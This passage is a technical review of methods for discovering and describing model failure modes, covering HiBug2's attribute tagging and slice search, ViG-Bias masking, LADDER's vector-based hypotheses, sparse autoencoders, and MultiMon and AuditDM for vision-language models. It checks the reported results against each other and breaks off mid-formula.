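HiBug2 produced more than 40 attributes for pose estimation, compared with ten from HiBug. They include whether the person is standing on one leg, how cluttered the background is and the camera angle. The yes-or-no attributes can also record that something is absent, which captions usually leave out. For example, one weak slice for an animal classifier contains white teddy bears that are not holding anything, which the classifier confuses with polar bears.

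The list still contains overlaps, despite instructions to avoid them, so one weakness can appear under several names. For example, "sharpness" and "is blurred" describe nearly the same thing, and "overall tone" and "overall colour temperature" have the same three tags.

Chen and colleagues compare attribute quality using examples rather than a score. For a photograph of a van, Domino gives "van" and "delivery", and HiBug gives "color: white" and "make: van". HiBug2 adds that the van is undamaged and fully visible, the background is cluttered and the image is sharp. These details are more likely to matter to a detector, but one example can't show how often the extra tags are right or useful.

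The direct evidence for coherence, meaning whether the images in a slice share the attributes in its name, is a user study with four participants who all worked in machine learning and computer vision. They used HiBug and HiBug2 to look for weak slices in a bear classifier, then chose the better system for coherence, coverage of the failures, usefulness for debugging and overall experience. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion. If they had chosen at random, all four would still have picked HiBug2 on a given criterion one time in 16. The criteria aren't independent, because someone who likes one system overall will probably favour it on every criterion. The study measured preferences, and people can prefer a description that doesn't predict errors.

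A repair experiment compared the systems more objectively. It used each system's weakest slices to choose 500 images to add to the bear classifier's training data. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% with HiBug2, 83.2% with HiBug and 81.7% with randomly chosen images. HiBug2's attributes helped, but its advantage over HiBug was only 0.7 percentage points.

### Searching the combinations

With 40 attributes with three possible tags each, there are about 267,000 possible slices defined by three tags and 7.4 million defined by four. HiBug2 has to find the weak ones without searching the whole dataset for each slice.

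The program builds the slices by adding one tag at a time, so "white" and "snow" are the parents of "white, snow". A slice cannot contain more images than its parent, because every white bear in snow is also a white bear. If fewer than ten images show a bear in snow, the program can therefore discard every slice that adds tags to "snow" without losing any slice of ten or more images.

Accuracy doesn't behave this way, because accuracy on all the white bears is the average of accuracy on white bears in snow and white bears elsewhere, weighted by the number of images in each group. If accuracy is lower on one of these groups than on white bears overall, it must be higher on the other. A slice with ordinary accuracy can therefore contain a smaller slice with very low accuracy, so the program can't discard slices just because the model does well on them.

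In an invented example of the search, a classifier is right on 80 of 100 photographs of toy bears. The attributes are colour (white or brown), pose (sitting or lying) and background (snow or room). A slice counts as weak if its accuracy is more than 20 percentage points below the overall 80%, or below 60%.

| Slice | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 25 | 62.5% | Not weak |
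| Sitting | 61 | 48 | 78.7% | Not weak |
| Snow | 24 | 14 | 58.3% | Weak |
| White, snow | 16 | 6 | 37.5% | Weak |
| White, room | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | Not weak |
| Sitting, snow | 17 | 10 | 58.8% | Dropped, as accuracy is higher than for "snow" |
| Brown, snow | 8 | | | Pruned, as it has under ten images |
| Lying, snow | 7 | | | Pruned, as it has under ten images |
| White, sitting, snow | 12 | 5 | 41.7% | Dropped, as accuracy is higher than for "white, snow" |

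The remaining slices all have accuracy above 60% or are too small. Three of the eight possible three-tag slices contain "brown, snow" or "lying, snow", so the program can ignore them. The "white" slice is not weak on its own, but adding "snow" lowers accuracy by 25 points and adding "room" raises it by almost 17.

The last step removes a slice if accuracy on it is higher than on a parent. "White, sitting, snow" would pass the 60% test, but "sitting" adds nothing to "white, snow". The final list contains only "snow" and "white, snow".

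In small slices, this last rule can depend on a single photograph. If the classifier had got one more sitting bear wrong and one more lying bear right in the white-and-snow group, accuracy would still be 37.5% for "white, snow" but would be 33.3% for "white, sitting, snow", so the longer description would stay on the list. Requiring a minimum drop in accuracy for each extra tag, as Rezaei and colleagues do, would prevent many of these accidental additions.

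Chen and colleagues timed HiBug2's search against a simple program that lists every combination and checks the whole dataset for each. HiBug2 was about 115 times as fast for three attributes and 510 times as fast for four. Against a version that searches only the images in the parent slice but doesn't prune, it was 12 times as fast for three attributes and 7 times as fast for four. At four attributes, most of the gain therefore comes from searching only the parent slice.

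Tagging takes more than 95% of HiBug2's running time, which is about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 requests running in parallel. The search therefore takes at most a minute and a half, but a search program 510 times slower could take almost 13 hours. The tags can be reused for every new version of the tested model.

### Hundreds of slices, fewer weaknesses

Chen and colleagues applied the search to photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, with 850 images per class. With three tags per slice and the same 20-point rule, they found 1,086 weak slices for a small classifier called ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. For example, BLIP often mistook black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained a man-made object, such as a zoo fence.

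The 499 slices for CLIP overlap and are not 499 separate weaknesses. With 40 attributes, every image belongs to 9,880 three-tag combinations, so a few difficult photographs can make a model look weak on many slices. Chen and colleagues tested this overlap by fine-tuning ResNet-18 on 20 new images of white, sitting teddy bears.

| Validation images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
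| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| In weak slices that share one of these tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| In weak slices that share neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

Accuracy improved greatly on the target slice. It also rose on the related slices, and Chen and colleagues conclude that slices are not distinct bugs. Accuracy on the unrelated slices fell by almost four points, so a developer who fixes one slice at a time could create new problems in others.

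They also compared the weakest tenth of the slices between models. The overlap averaged 86% for four object detectors, 73% for four pose-estimation models and 31% for the three classifiers. They argue that detectors struggle with the same inherently difficult images, while a classifier's failures depend more on its training data. This seems plausible, but the pose-estimation models were also four sizes of the same design, and ResNet-18 was trained very differently from CLIP and BLIP.

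### Slices that the validation set does not contain

HiBug2 has two ways to predict difficult tag combinations that may have few or no examples in the validation set. Tag substitution takes a known weak slice and replaces one tag with the most similar tag of the same attribute, using CLIP text vectors to measure similarity. For example, "white bear, sitting, snow" might become "white bear, sitting, ice". The instruction-based method gives GPT the list of attributes and tags and asks it for combinations likely to cause errors, without telling it anything about the tested model.

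Both methods produced 100 slices for the bear classifier, 20 for pose estimation and 40 for object detection. Chen and colleagues then compared the model's average performance on the predicted slices with its overall performance.

| Method | Bear classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag substitution | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Instructions to GPT | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

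The introduction to *HiBug2* presents the 64.6% fall as a classification result, but the results table shows that it is for object detection. The fall is in intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. The percentages in the paper's repair results are relative changes, and the 64.6% probably is too. If so, an average of 0.70 would fall to about 0.25.

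A fall this large suggests that the predictions are useful, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many images each predicted slice contained or where those images came from. The average also doesn't show how many predictions were right, because a few slices where the model does very badly can lower it.

Tag substitution has another advantage in this test because it keeps two of the three tags from a slice already known to be weak. A detector that fails on distant, mostly hidden cars will probably fail on them whether they are grey or silver, so the large fall may come mainly from the two unchanged tags. Comparing the predicted slices with others that share those two tags would show whether choosing a similar third tag helps.

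GPT had no information about the tested models, but its instruction-based suggestions were still harder than average in all three tasks. For bears, they were much harder than those from tag substitution. Because the suggestions aren't tailored to one model, they could also serve as a standard set of difficult cases for comparing several models.

### When the tags are wrong

HiBug2's descriptions are guaranteed to fit their slices only if the tags are correct, and no later step checks the tags. Chen and colleagues argue that occasional tagging errors make a slice slightly less coherent without changing its average accuracy much. This is reasonable for common tags but not for rare ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a bear behind a fence, and the tagger is right 95% of the time. It will tag 19 of these images correctly but also put the "fence" tag on 49 images without a fence, so only 28%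 of the slice is correct. If the classifier is right on 40% of the real fence images and 85% of the others, its accuracy on the tagged slice will be about 72%. The measured gap from overall accuracy will then be 12 points instead of the real 44, too small to meet a 20-point threshold.

Systematic tagging errors can create a false hypothesis instead of hiding a true one. If the tagger calls most backlit bears "black", and the classifier fails on backlit bears of every colour, HiBug2 will report a weakness on black bears. The report will look convincing because accuracy on the images tagged "black" is low. A developer can catch this by looking at a few dozen of those images, especially the ones the classifier got wrong.

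The attribute list is the other weak point. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in the HiBug paper that ChatGPT may not suggest relevant attributes for an unusual task, and that biases in the models can leave some weaknesses undiscovered. Users can add attributes themselves, which helps when they already suspect a particular weakness. HiBug2's image pairs make the list less dependent on guesses.

### How HiBug2 does in later comparisons

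Konforti and colleagues used HiBug2 as a baseline on four datasets with two known weaknesses each. To measure Precision@10, they matched each known weakness with the best slice and counted how many of that slice's top ten images belong to the weakness. These are the scores for an ordinary classifier.

| Dataset | HiBug2 | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | 0.60 | 0.61 |
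| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of handwritten digits) | 0.55 | 0.44 |

HiBug2 did clearly worse than Domino on two datasets whose weaknesses depend on the background, even though background is one of HiBug2's three attribute categories. This may be partly because the measure suits methods that rank images by how well they belong to a slice. A tag either applies to an image or doesn't, so the choice of a top ten is somewhat arbitrary. Still, the results don't support the idea that tagging first always recovers a known weakness more accurately.

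Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 0.78 and 1.0 on concept bottleneck models, while HiBug2 scored between 0.20 and 0.60. But their method used concept labels that included the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum, which were both part of the planted weaknesses, whereas HiBug2 had to generate its own attributes.

*GH-ESD* compares the methods on object detection. Three researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 failure patterns, and annotators marked which objects fitted each pattern. On this benchmark, an adapted version of HiBug had a Precision@10 of 0.31, HiBug2 scored 0.63 and GH-ESD scored 0.73. HiBug2's score stayed the same when Gemini replaced its GPT model, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular language model.

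HiBug2 also returned far more results than GH-ESD, with 3,666 slices compared with 102 hypotheses. A language model judged 36% of HiBug2's slices and 74% of GH-ESD's hypotheses relevant to one of the 21 patterns. HiBug2 covered 71% of the patterns and GH-ESD covered 90%. HiBug2 therefore had about 1,300 relevant slices for 15 patterns, so a reader would have to work through many near-duplicates. The same team developed GH-ESD and the benchmark, and the judge was the Gemini model that had helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its ratings may have been biased towards their wording.

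*GH-ESD* attributes the difference partly to relations between objects. The hypothesis "bicycle partially occluded by a person" specifies what is hiding the bicycle, which the tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't. But a yes-or-no attribute can also describe a relation. For example, HiBug2's list for pose estimation includes whether the background is similar in colour to the main object. HiBug2 could find the bicycle pattern if GPT suggested "is occluded by a person" as an attribute, so the main obstacle is getting the right attribute onto the list.

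## ViG-Bias and LADDER: using the classifier's own evidence

The tags in HiBug2 and the captions in Bias-to-Text and VisDiff come from models that have no information about how the tested classifier reached its prediction. A captioner describes whatever is prominent in an image, which may not be what the classifier relied on. For example, it may describe a portrait of a blond man at a microphone as a singer on a stage, although the classifier went wrong because of his beard.

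ViG-Bias and LADDER, two systems from 2024, take evidence from the classifier before producing a description. ViG-Bias uses the image regions that affected the prediction. LADDER uses the vector the classifier computes for the image just before predicting a class.

### Masking the image before naming

*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) adds one step before existing methods. It computes a heat map of the image regions that drove the classifier's prediction, blanks out the rest of the image and passes the result to the existing method. The paper tests this step with Bias-to-Text, Domino and FACTS. FACTS first trains the classifier to rely more heavily on shortcuts, then clusters the images much as Domino does.

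The heat map comes from Grad-CAM, a technique for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, and each grid records where in the image some pattern occurs. For each feature map Bᵥ, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score of a class would change if each cell changed slightly. It averages these values over the whole grid to get a single weight αᵥ. The heat map is then

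heat = max(0, Σ αᵥBᵥ)

stretched to the size of the image and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. ViG-Bias keeps the pixels whose heat reaches a threshold τ. If the heat is 0.9 on a face, 0.3 on the hair and 0.1 on the stage behind, a threshold of 0.5 leaves only the face, and the captioner can no longer mention the stage.

To check that heat maps point to misleading features, Marani and colleagues used a segmentation program to outline the hair and the face in CelebA portraits. They measured how much the hottest region of each heat map overlapped each outline. In portraits that go against the link between blond hair and women, the hottest region overlapped the face much more than the hair.

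This fits the idea that the classifier uses facial features to judge hair colour, but the shapes of faces and hair may explain some of the result. A face is a compact area near the centre of a portrait, and hair is an irregular border around it, so a coarse heat map will match a face more easily. A heat map also shows only where the evidence is, so the captioner still has to choose between the gender, age, expression and make-up visible in the same face.

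### With and without the mask

Marani and colleagues used Precision@10 to compare each method with its masked version. One of their datasets, NICO++, contains photographs of objects and animals in various surroundings, and they used three versions of it.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ 75 | NICO++ 90 | NICO++ 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90 / 92 | 87 / 90 | 24 / 25 | 24 / 24 | 24 / 25.4 |
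| Bias-to-Text | 92 / 97 | 64 / 70 | – | – | – |
| FACTS | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 55 / 60 | 60.8 / 66.7 | 61 / 65 |

Each cell gives the percentage without and with the mask. Masking never lowers the score, but the largest gain is six points, less than one extra correct image in each top ten. Other details of the set-up affect the score far more, since Domino scored much lower on Waterbirds and CelebA in Konforti and colleagues' tests.

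Precision@10 also measures how well a method groups images, not how well it describes them. A more relevant experiment added Bias-to-Text keywords to CLIP's prompts and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group. With keywords from masked images, this accuracy rose from 55.0% to 63.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.5% to 78.2% on CelebA.

Marani and colleagues write that worst-group accuracy improved on every dataset, but they report a fall from 77.1% to 74.6% on NICO++ 95. The 77.1% can't be right, because the average accuracy listed beside it is 75.0%, and the worst group can't do better than the average. If the two numbers were swapped by mistake, worst-group accuracy still fell with masking, from 75.0% to 74.6%.

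Keywords can also supply group labels for retraining. On CelebA, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.8% without the mask and 91.0% with it. But Kim and colleagues had reported 90.4% for the unmasked method, and the gain shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.6 if their figure is the baseline. The masked version also did better than retraining with CelebA's real gender labels (88.4%), which suggests that differences of two or three points may have little to do with the quality of the description.

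The method can only find features that a heat map can locate. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss image-wide effects, such as noise or a change in brightness between two cameras. Blanking out most of the image may also remove context that a good description needs, such as the person holding a fish.

### Heat on pixels that cannot matter

A more basic objection is that Grad-CAM can highlight regions that had no effect on the prediction, because it uses a single weight αᵥ for each feature map. Suppose a map has two cells, both with the value 2, and the later layers multiply the top cell by 1 and the bottom cell by 0. Grad-CAM averages these multipliers to get a weight of 0.5, so both cells get a heat of 1, even though changing the bottom cell would not affect the prediction.

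Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, show that this happens in full-sized networks. They trained a version of the standard image classifier VGG16 with the connections from the bottom nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps fixed at zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, about a quarter of the image, could not affect the output. The right class was still among the network's top five predictions 87% of the time. When they gave it pictures with one object in the area that could affect the output and another of the same class below, Grad-CAM also highlighted much of the lower area.

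They also prove a version of this result for a small network with random weights, whose final layer ignores the lower half of each feature map. With V filters, where V is more than 20, the expected heat at any position is at least

((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (s²/hw) · ‖m‖

Here h × w and h′ × w′ are the sizes of the grids before and after a pooling step, s² is the variance of the random weights, and ‖m‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values in the patch at that position. The bound is the same in both halves, so any patch that isn't completely black gets some heat on average. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, so the VGG16 experiment is needed.

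The problem should be smaller in networks such as ResNet-50, because they average each feature map over all its cells before the final layer, which gives every cell the same weight. But each cell still depends on a large part of the image, so the pixels directly under a highlighted cell aren't necessarily the ones that mattered.

Covering a region and running the model again is a more direct test. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses a version of this to find adversarial patches, which are small areas altered to fool a model. They slide a mask across the image until a separate network predicts that CLIP will be right, then have CLIP classify the masked image. This corrected 81.2% of the failures that patches caused on ImageNet. A patch is an easy case, though, because it is small and the image can be recognized without it.

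### From the classifier's vector to a hypothesis

LADDER works with the classifier's internal vector, which it translates into CLIP's space. If Φ(x) is the classifier's vector for image x and Ψ(x) is CLIP's, the translation is

π(Φ(x)) = WᵀΦ(x) + b

where W and b minimise the average squared distance between π(Φ(x)) and Ψ(x) over the training images. After this step, LADDER can compare what the classifier has computed about an image with any piece of text.

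For one class at a time, it then subtracts the average translated vector of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones:

Δ = average π(Φ(x)) over successes − average π(Φ(x)) over errors

LADDER scores every sentence in a collection by the dot product of Δ with the sentence's text vector and keeps the top 200 for photographs or the top 100 for medical images. This is close to Domino's calculation, but it uses the classifier's translated vectors instead of CLIP's and has the opposite sign. LADDER therefore looks for what the correctly classified images have and the errors lack, which lets it find an absence, such as a missing chest tube.

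For photographs, the sentences are captions of the validation images. The top captions for correctly classified waterbirds describe seagulls on docks and ducks in the ocean. GPT-4o gets the list but no images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. It also writes five test sentences for each attribute. Ghosh and colleagues, who developed LADDER, kept words such as "water", "gender" and "tube" out of the instructions to avoid giving away the answers.

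To test a hypothesis H, LADDER averages the vectors of its five sentences into a single vector t and gives each image the score

s(x) = π(Φ(x)) · t

Images with a score below a threshold count as lacking the attribute. If their error rate is at least 10% higher than that of the whole class, they form an error slice.

A language model can combine details that a tagger would list separately. Ghosh and colleagues pasted a yellow box and a red box onto bird photographs, placing the yellow box on the left in 95% of the training images of one class. LADDER's first hypothesis was the relative position of the boxes. It could propose this only because the captions described the boxes. Its other four hypotheses included small birds and birds on branches.

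### Results on photographs and medical images

According to *LADDER*, accuracy on waterbirds was 97.3% for flying birds and 68.6% for the rest. Among patients with pneumothorax, accuracy was about 98% with a chest tube and 31% without. LADDER's Precision@10 on medical images was about 50% higher than that of Domino and FACTS.

The individual hypotheses match the known shortcuts less closely. For blond faces, where the shortcut is gender, the closest hypotheses were "woman with long hair", "woman wearing red dress" and "a black jacket". The first two mention gender but are much too narrow. For landbirds, where the shortcut is a land background, one hypothesis was a bird in flight. Its test sentences include one about a bird flying over treetops and another about a bird flying low over a river, so the score partly measures the scenery.

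LADDER's ImageNet hypotheses for the horizontal bar class (the gymnastics equipment) include "black ant" and "yellow flower", with accuracy about 10 and 7 points higher, respectively, on images that supposedly have the attribute. The figures are almost identical to those for the ant class, so someone may have copied the rows by mistake. If the figures are real, descriptions that have nothing to do with the images can pass LADDER's test.

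Ghosh and colleagues also used the hypotheses to repair the classifiers. For each hypothesis, they used the scores s(x) to label images as having or lacking the attribute, then retrained the classifier's final layer on a balanced mixture. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, which for chest X-rays is pneumothorax patients without a tube.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | DFR | LADDER |
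|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 84.5% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 62.2% | 87.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| NIH chest X-rays | 60.3% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| RSNA mammograms | 69.8% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| VinDr mammograms | 45.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

JTT ("just train twice") is the baseline from the Bias-to-Text comparison, and DFR retrains the final layer using real group labels. LADDER did better than both without such labels, most of all on one of the mammogram datasets, but average accuracy on CelebA fell from 94.1% to 89.8%.

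For mammograms, the "shortcut" is calcification, small deposits of calcium in the breast. Unlike a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, calcification can be a real sign of cancer. Lower accuracy on cancers without it may just mean these cancers are harder to see.

### Radiology reports as a source of words

General captioners describe X-rays badly, so LADDER takes its sentences for chest X-rays from radiologists' reports. The reports come from the MIMIC-CXR collection and the X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so the text and the images belong to different patients. LADDER can use reports from other patients because it only needs a supply of expert phrases. A medical version of CLIP matches the text to the images.

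Several of the top sentences for pneumothorax contain relevant details from radiologists, such as the presence of chest tubes. Others describe loculated pneumothorax, in which air is trapped in a pocket. But radiologists also refer to earlier scans and past treatment. One retrieved sentence mentions a previous drainage of fluid, which may not be visible in the current image.

The mammogram sentences come from templates, not ordinary reports. A research team had worked with a radiologist to write the templates and fill them with a limited set of findings, such as masses, calcifications and skin thickening, along with their positions. LADDER therefore still relies on a fixed list here, which it was supposed to avoid, although an expert helped to write the list.

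Ghosh and colleagues found that real chest X-ray reports worked better than text generated by two medical models, cheXagent and RaDialog. But the generated text also skipped a selection step. GPT-4o received descriptions of the correctly classified images only, without any selection of the sentences that distinguish them from the errors. In Shen and colleagues' tests of RadDiff, real reports helped only slightly. For photographs, generated descriptions did about as well as LADDER's usual retrieval.

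### Does the vector show what the classifier uses?

Using the classifier's own vector seems to only partly answer the complaint that descriptions come from outside models. If the vector contains no information about the background, the translation can't recover the background of a particular image. It can still produce a likely one, because W and b are fitted to the training images and so reflect which things tend to occur together there.

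Suppose a classifier ignores the background and recognises waterbirds only by their shape. Most waterbirds in the training data are on water, so the translation will turn "shaped like a waterbird" into a CLIP vector that partly represents water. A duck that the classifier mistakes for a landbird will get a vector that represents water less strongly, even if the duck is swimming. Δ will then point towards water, and the top sentences will mention oceans.

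LADDER's test would not catch this mistake, because the score s(x) uses the same translated vector. The misclassified duck would count as a bird without water, and accuracy on such birds would be low, so the test would appear to support a false hypothesis.

The chest X-ray results suggest that this matters in practice. Accuracy is 31% on the patients LADDER's score places in the group without a tube. The same kind of classifier has an accuracy of 60.3% on the patients without a tube according to separate annotations. The threshold and the choice of images may explain part of the difference, but a score based on the classifier's vector would also tend to select images the classifier gets wrong.

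*Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that a linear classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's internal vectors can be highly accurate while relying on features that merely accompany the concept. LADDER's translation is also a linear fit, so it may have the same problem.

A developer could avoid the circularity by using ordinary CLIP vectors or human annotations to decide which images show the attribute. Ghosh and colleagues did something similar with mammogram records. They gave GPT-4o the records of correctly classified cancer patients, including age and technical settings, and tested its suggestions against the recorded values. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and by 10 points between two formats for storing brightness. ViG-Bias would miss image-wide effects like the difference between formats.

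The repair results are also better evidence than the slice test, because they measure accuracy on groups with known labels. They show that LADDER's hypotheses are useful for choosing training images, but not that each description is right, since JTT also brings a large improvement on most of the datasets without describing anything.

Neither ViG-Bias nor LADDER shows that the classifier uses the feature that the system names. ViG-Bias gives a location, which may be wrong, and a captioner must then infer what mattered there. LADDER describes information that the vector seems to contain, but the final layer may ignore some of it. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, by contrast first looks for attributes that are correlated with a label in the training data, then tests causally which of them the classifier relies on.

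### Naming errors with sparse autoencoders

Recent work splits the internal vector into smaller parts instead of translating it whole. Ma and colleagues do this for CLIP with a sparse autoencoder that has 49,152 features. A second network uses the 300 most active features to predict whether CLIP will classify an image correctly. On ImageNet, including corrupted and attacked images, this network separated errors from successes with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 when it used the original vectors.

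This shows that the features carry information about errors, but turning that information into a phrase is harder. Ma and colleagues represent each feature by the ten images that activate it most, and a person has to work out what the images have in common. Of the 2,458 features with the highest average activation, only 627 had images that shared a concept typical of one class, such as acoustic guitars or pool tables.

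They then counted the most frequently active features by kind. For correctly classified images, 703 of the top 1,000 were specific to a class. For errors on unaltered images, only 586 were, and features shared by many classes replaced the others. When they corrupted images of triumphal arches, one feature that disappeared represented the underside of an arch, and one that appeared had example images that were similar in style but had no common subject.

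The features that disappear are therefore the easiest to name, but we learn little from them except that CLIP failed to recognise the object. The features that appear might explain the mistake, but they are the hardest to name. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses a more practical problem, the large number of features. It ranks them by their relationship to a text classifier's predictions and errors, so that a person can start with the most relevant ones.

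Sparse autoencoders also let researchers switch a feature off and see whether the prediction changes. When CLIP misclassified a truck as an automobile, Ma and colleagues set the automobile features to zero and rebuilt the vector, and the prediction changed to "truck". This is causal evidence that those features supported the wrong answer. But removing them would make "automobile" less likely for almost any image, so the result doesn't explain what was unusual about this truck. To support a failure hypothesis such as "trucks in snow", researchers would have to switch off a snow feature across all the misclassified trucks and count how many predictions became correct.

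## MultiMon and its successors: summarising the errors of vision-language models

Vision-language models work with text as well as images. Some answer questions about a picture, while text-to-image models draw a picture from a written prompt. An error therefore consists of a prompt, an image and sometimes an answer, and the cause may lie in any of them. If a model draws a sofa when someone asks for "a room with no furniture", the pattern to look for is in the wording of the prompt, which a caption of the picture would miss because it would only mention the sofa.

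Open-ended questions and prompts also often lack the classes and correct labels that come with a classifier's errors, so someone has to judge whether an answer is wrong, and there is no obvious contrast set.

### Fourteen names from 150 pairs of sentences

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) presented MultiMon, a system that finds errors in how models process prompts. It examines CLIP's text encoder, which turns sentences into vectors and is used by many text-to-image models. If two sentences describe different scenes but get nearly the same vector, a model that uses the encoder will probably draw at least one of them wrongly. Tong and colleagues call such a match erroneous agreement, and finding it requires no labels or images.

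MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a collection and keeps the pairs that differ enough in meaning, defined as a similarity of at most 0.7 as measured with a second language model, DistilRoBERTa. This left about 2.1 million pairs from COCO captions and 34,000 from SNLI, another collection of sentences. MultiMon then gives GPT-4 only the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, because a longer list would not have fitted into the prompt.

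Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list as many general types of failure as it could find in these pairs. The differences had to matter visually, and each description had to be specific enough for someone to produce new examples from it. They ran the prompt three times and combined the lists, which gave 14 categories across the two collections.

Most of the categories describe a way of changing a sentence. They include negation, quantifiers ("few" or "many"), numbers, tense, spatial relations and swapped roles, as in "A man teaching a woman" and "A woman teaching a man". Others are vaguer, such as "subtle differences". Some categories overlap. For example, "A forest with no trees" would fit both "negation" and "absence vs presence".

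From the same collections, Claude v1.3 produced 11 categories and GPT-3.5 produced eight, so the number of categories is weak evidence of how many separate weaknesses CLIP has. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues more generally that such categories depend on how finely their author divides the errors, and are only a noisy proxy for underlying failure modes that nobody can observe directly.

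MultiMon also gives GPT-4 no contrast set of sentence pairs that CLIP tells apart. A few confused pairs could therefore suggest a category even if CLIP usually distinguishes sentences of that kind. GPT-4 may also name a weakness that it could guess without the pairs. When Tong and colleagues prompted it for categories without the scraped pairs, it named two of the 14, "homonyms" and "subtle differences".

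### Writing new failures from the description

To test a category, Tong and colleagues give GPT-4 the category's description but none of the scraped pairs. They ask for 41 pairs of prompts that a model with this failure might encode similarly even though the two prompts call for different images. They then ask for 41 more. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

This tests the description because the new pairs have to be generated from its words. A description that only sounds right for the original examples will produce pairs that CLIP separates easily. This happened with "homonyms", where only one of the 82 new pairs succeeded. "Homonyms" was also one of the two categories that GPT-4 had named without being given any data, so it may reflect what GPT-4 had learned in training about language models more than what was in the pairs.

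Most categories did much better. Negation succeeded every time, and seven of the 14 categories had success rates of at least 75%. According to the paper's text, 12 reached 50%, but its results table has only 11. "Attribute differences" (35%) and "action state" (42%) also fell short.

The score applies to a category's full description, not just its heading. Tong and colleagues matched one of Claude's categories with "homonyms", but Claude's description is about metaphorical and abstract language. When GPT-4 wrote pairs from that description, 48% of them succeeded.

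### What a high success rate can hide

A success rate also depends on which model writes the new pairs. Tong and colleagues gave seven of GPT-4's descriptions to three different writers.

| Category | GPT-4 writes | Claude writes | GPT-3.5 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tense | 96% | 97% | 4% |
| Quantifiers | 99% | 66% | 0% |
| Swapped roles | 92% | 100% | 76% |
| Absence vs presence | 92% | 90% | 11% |
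| Homonyms | 1% | 51% | 0% |
| Subtle differences | 87% | 100% | 80% |

Tong and colleagues suggest that the test may underestimate a description, because a better writer would follow it more faithfully. The test may also overestimate a description, because the writer is trying to find pairs that CLIP will confuse. The 100% for negation is therefore a rate among deliberately chosen examples, and doesn't measure how often CLIP confuses ordinary negated captions with their opposites.

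A writer can also get high similarity by changing very little. "A bowl with many apples" and "A bowl with few apples" share four of their five words, and CLIP might give them similar vectors whichever word differed. Comparing this pair with other pairs that differ by one word, outside the 14 categories, would show how much the word "few" matters.

The success rate also varies with subject matter. For "intensity", which covers pairs such as a light rain and a heavy downpour, it was 63% in general, 95% when Tong and colleagues asked for sentences about self-driving cars, and 39% for sentences about the game Pokémon Go. The rate for negation stayed at 100% in both settings, so that finding is more robust.

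High similarity between two vectors is only a sign that the pictures will be wrong, so two of the researchers looked at images from four text-to-image systems without knowing where each prompt came from. They judged that 80% of 100 new pairs led to at least one wrong image, compared with 20.5% for a baseline that derived its categories from random pairs of captions. This is good evidence that MultiMon finds real failures, although the baseline doesn't control for how alike the two sentences are.

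The researchers also marked about 9% of MultiMon's prompts as visually identical. A runner crossing the finish line looks much like a runner who has just crossed it, so an evaluator could match a correct picture to the wrong prompt and record a failure. This problem matters most for categories like tense, which are not separated out in the 80% figure.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) studies language-model agents and uses a related but more varied test. It creates "sibling tasks" that keep the supposed trigger of a failure but change the domain, the data or the output format. If the failure depended on the original subject matter, it should disappear in the sibling tasks.

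### Naming the failures of models that answer questions

Newer systems often generate the errors before summarising them. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced AuditDM, which trains one vision-language model, the auditor, to expose the weaknesses of another. The auditor takes an image and writes a difficult question about it or instructions for altering it. Training rewards the auditor when the tested model's answer differs in meaning from the consensus answer of a group of reference models.

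To name the failures, Gemma3 summarises the root cause of each one and assigns it a weakness category. Liu and colleagues report more than 20 types of failure and use them to compare two sizes of PaliGemma2. The 3B version (three billion parameters) was weaker at reading clocks, comparing sizes and world knowledge. The 28B version was weaker at counting and recognising colours, and it hallucinated more.

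They tested the auditor on 20,000 image-question pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers, and people checked the cases where the two disagreed. The auditor exposed a genuine error in 91.1% of attempts, compared with 21.4% for the same system without training. Because the auditor did not write these new items from the category names, the result shows that it finds errors but not whether "counting" describes them well. MultiMon's test would require writing new questions from the name "counting" and measuring how often the 28B model gets them wrong.

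AuditDM can also miss a weakness that the reference models share, since they would then agree with the tested model's wrong answer.

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, likewise train a model to write hard questions, here about 1,000 COCO photographs. The reward for a question is, leaving out two scaling factors,

R = Δ · V · (1 − C) − (1 − V)

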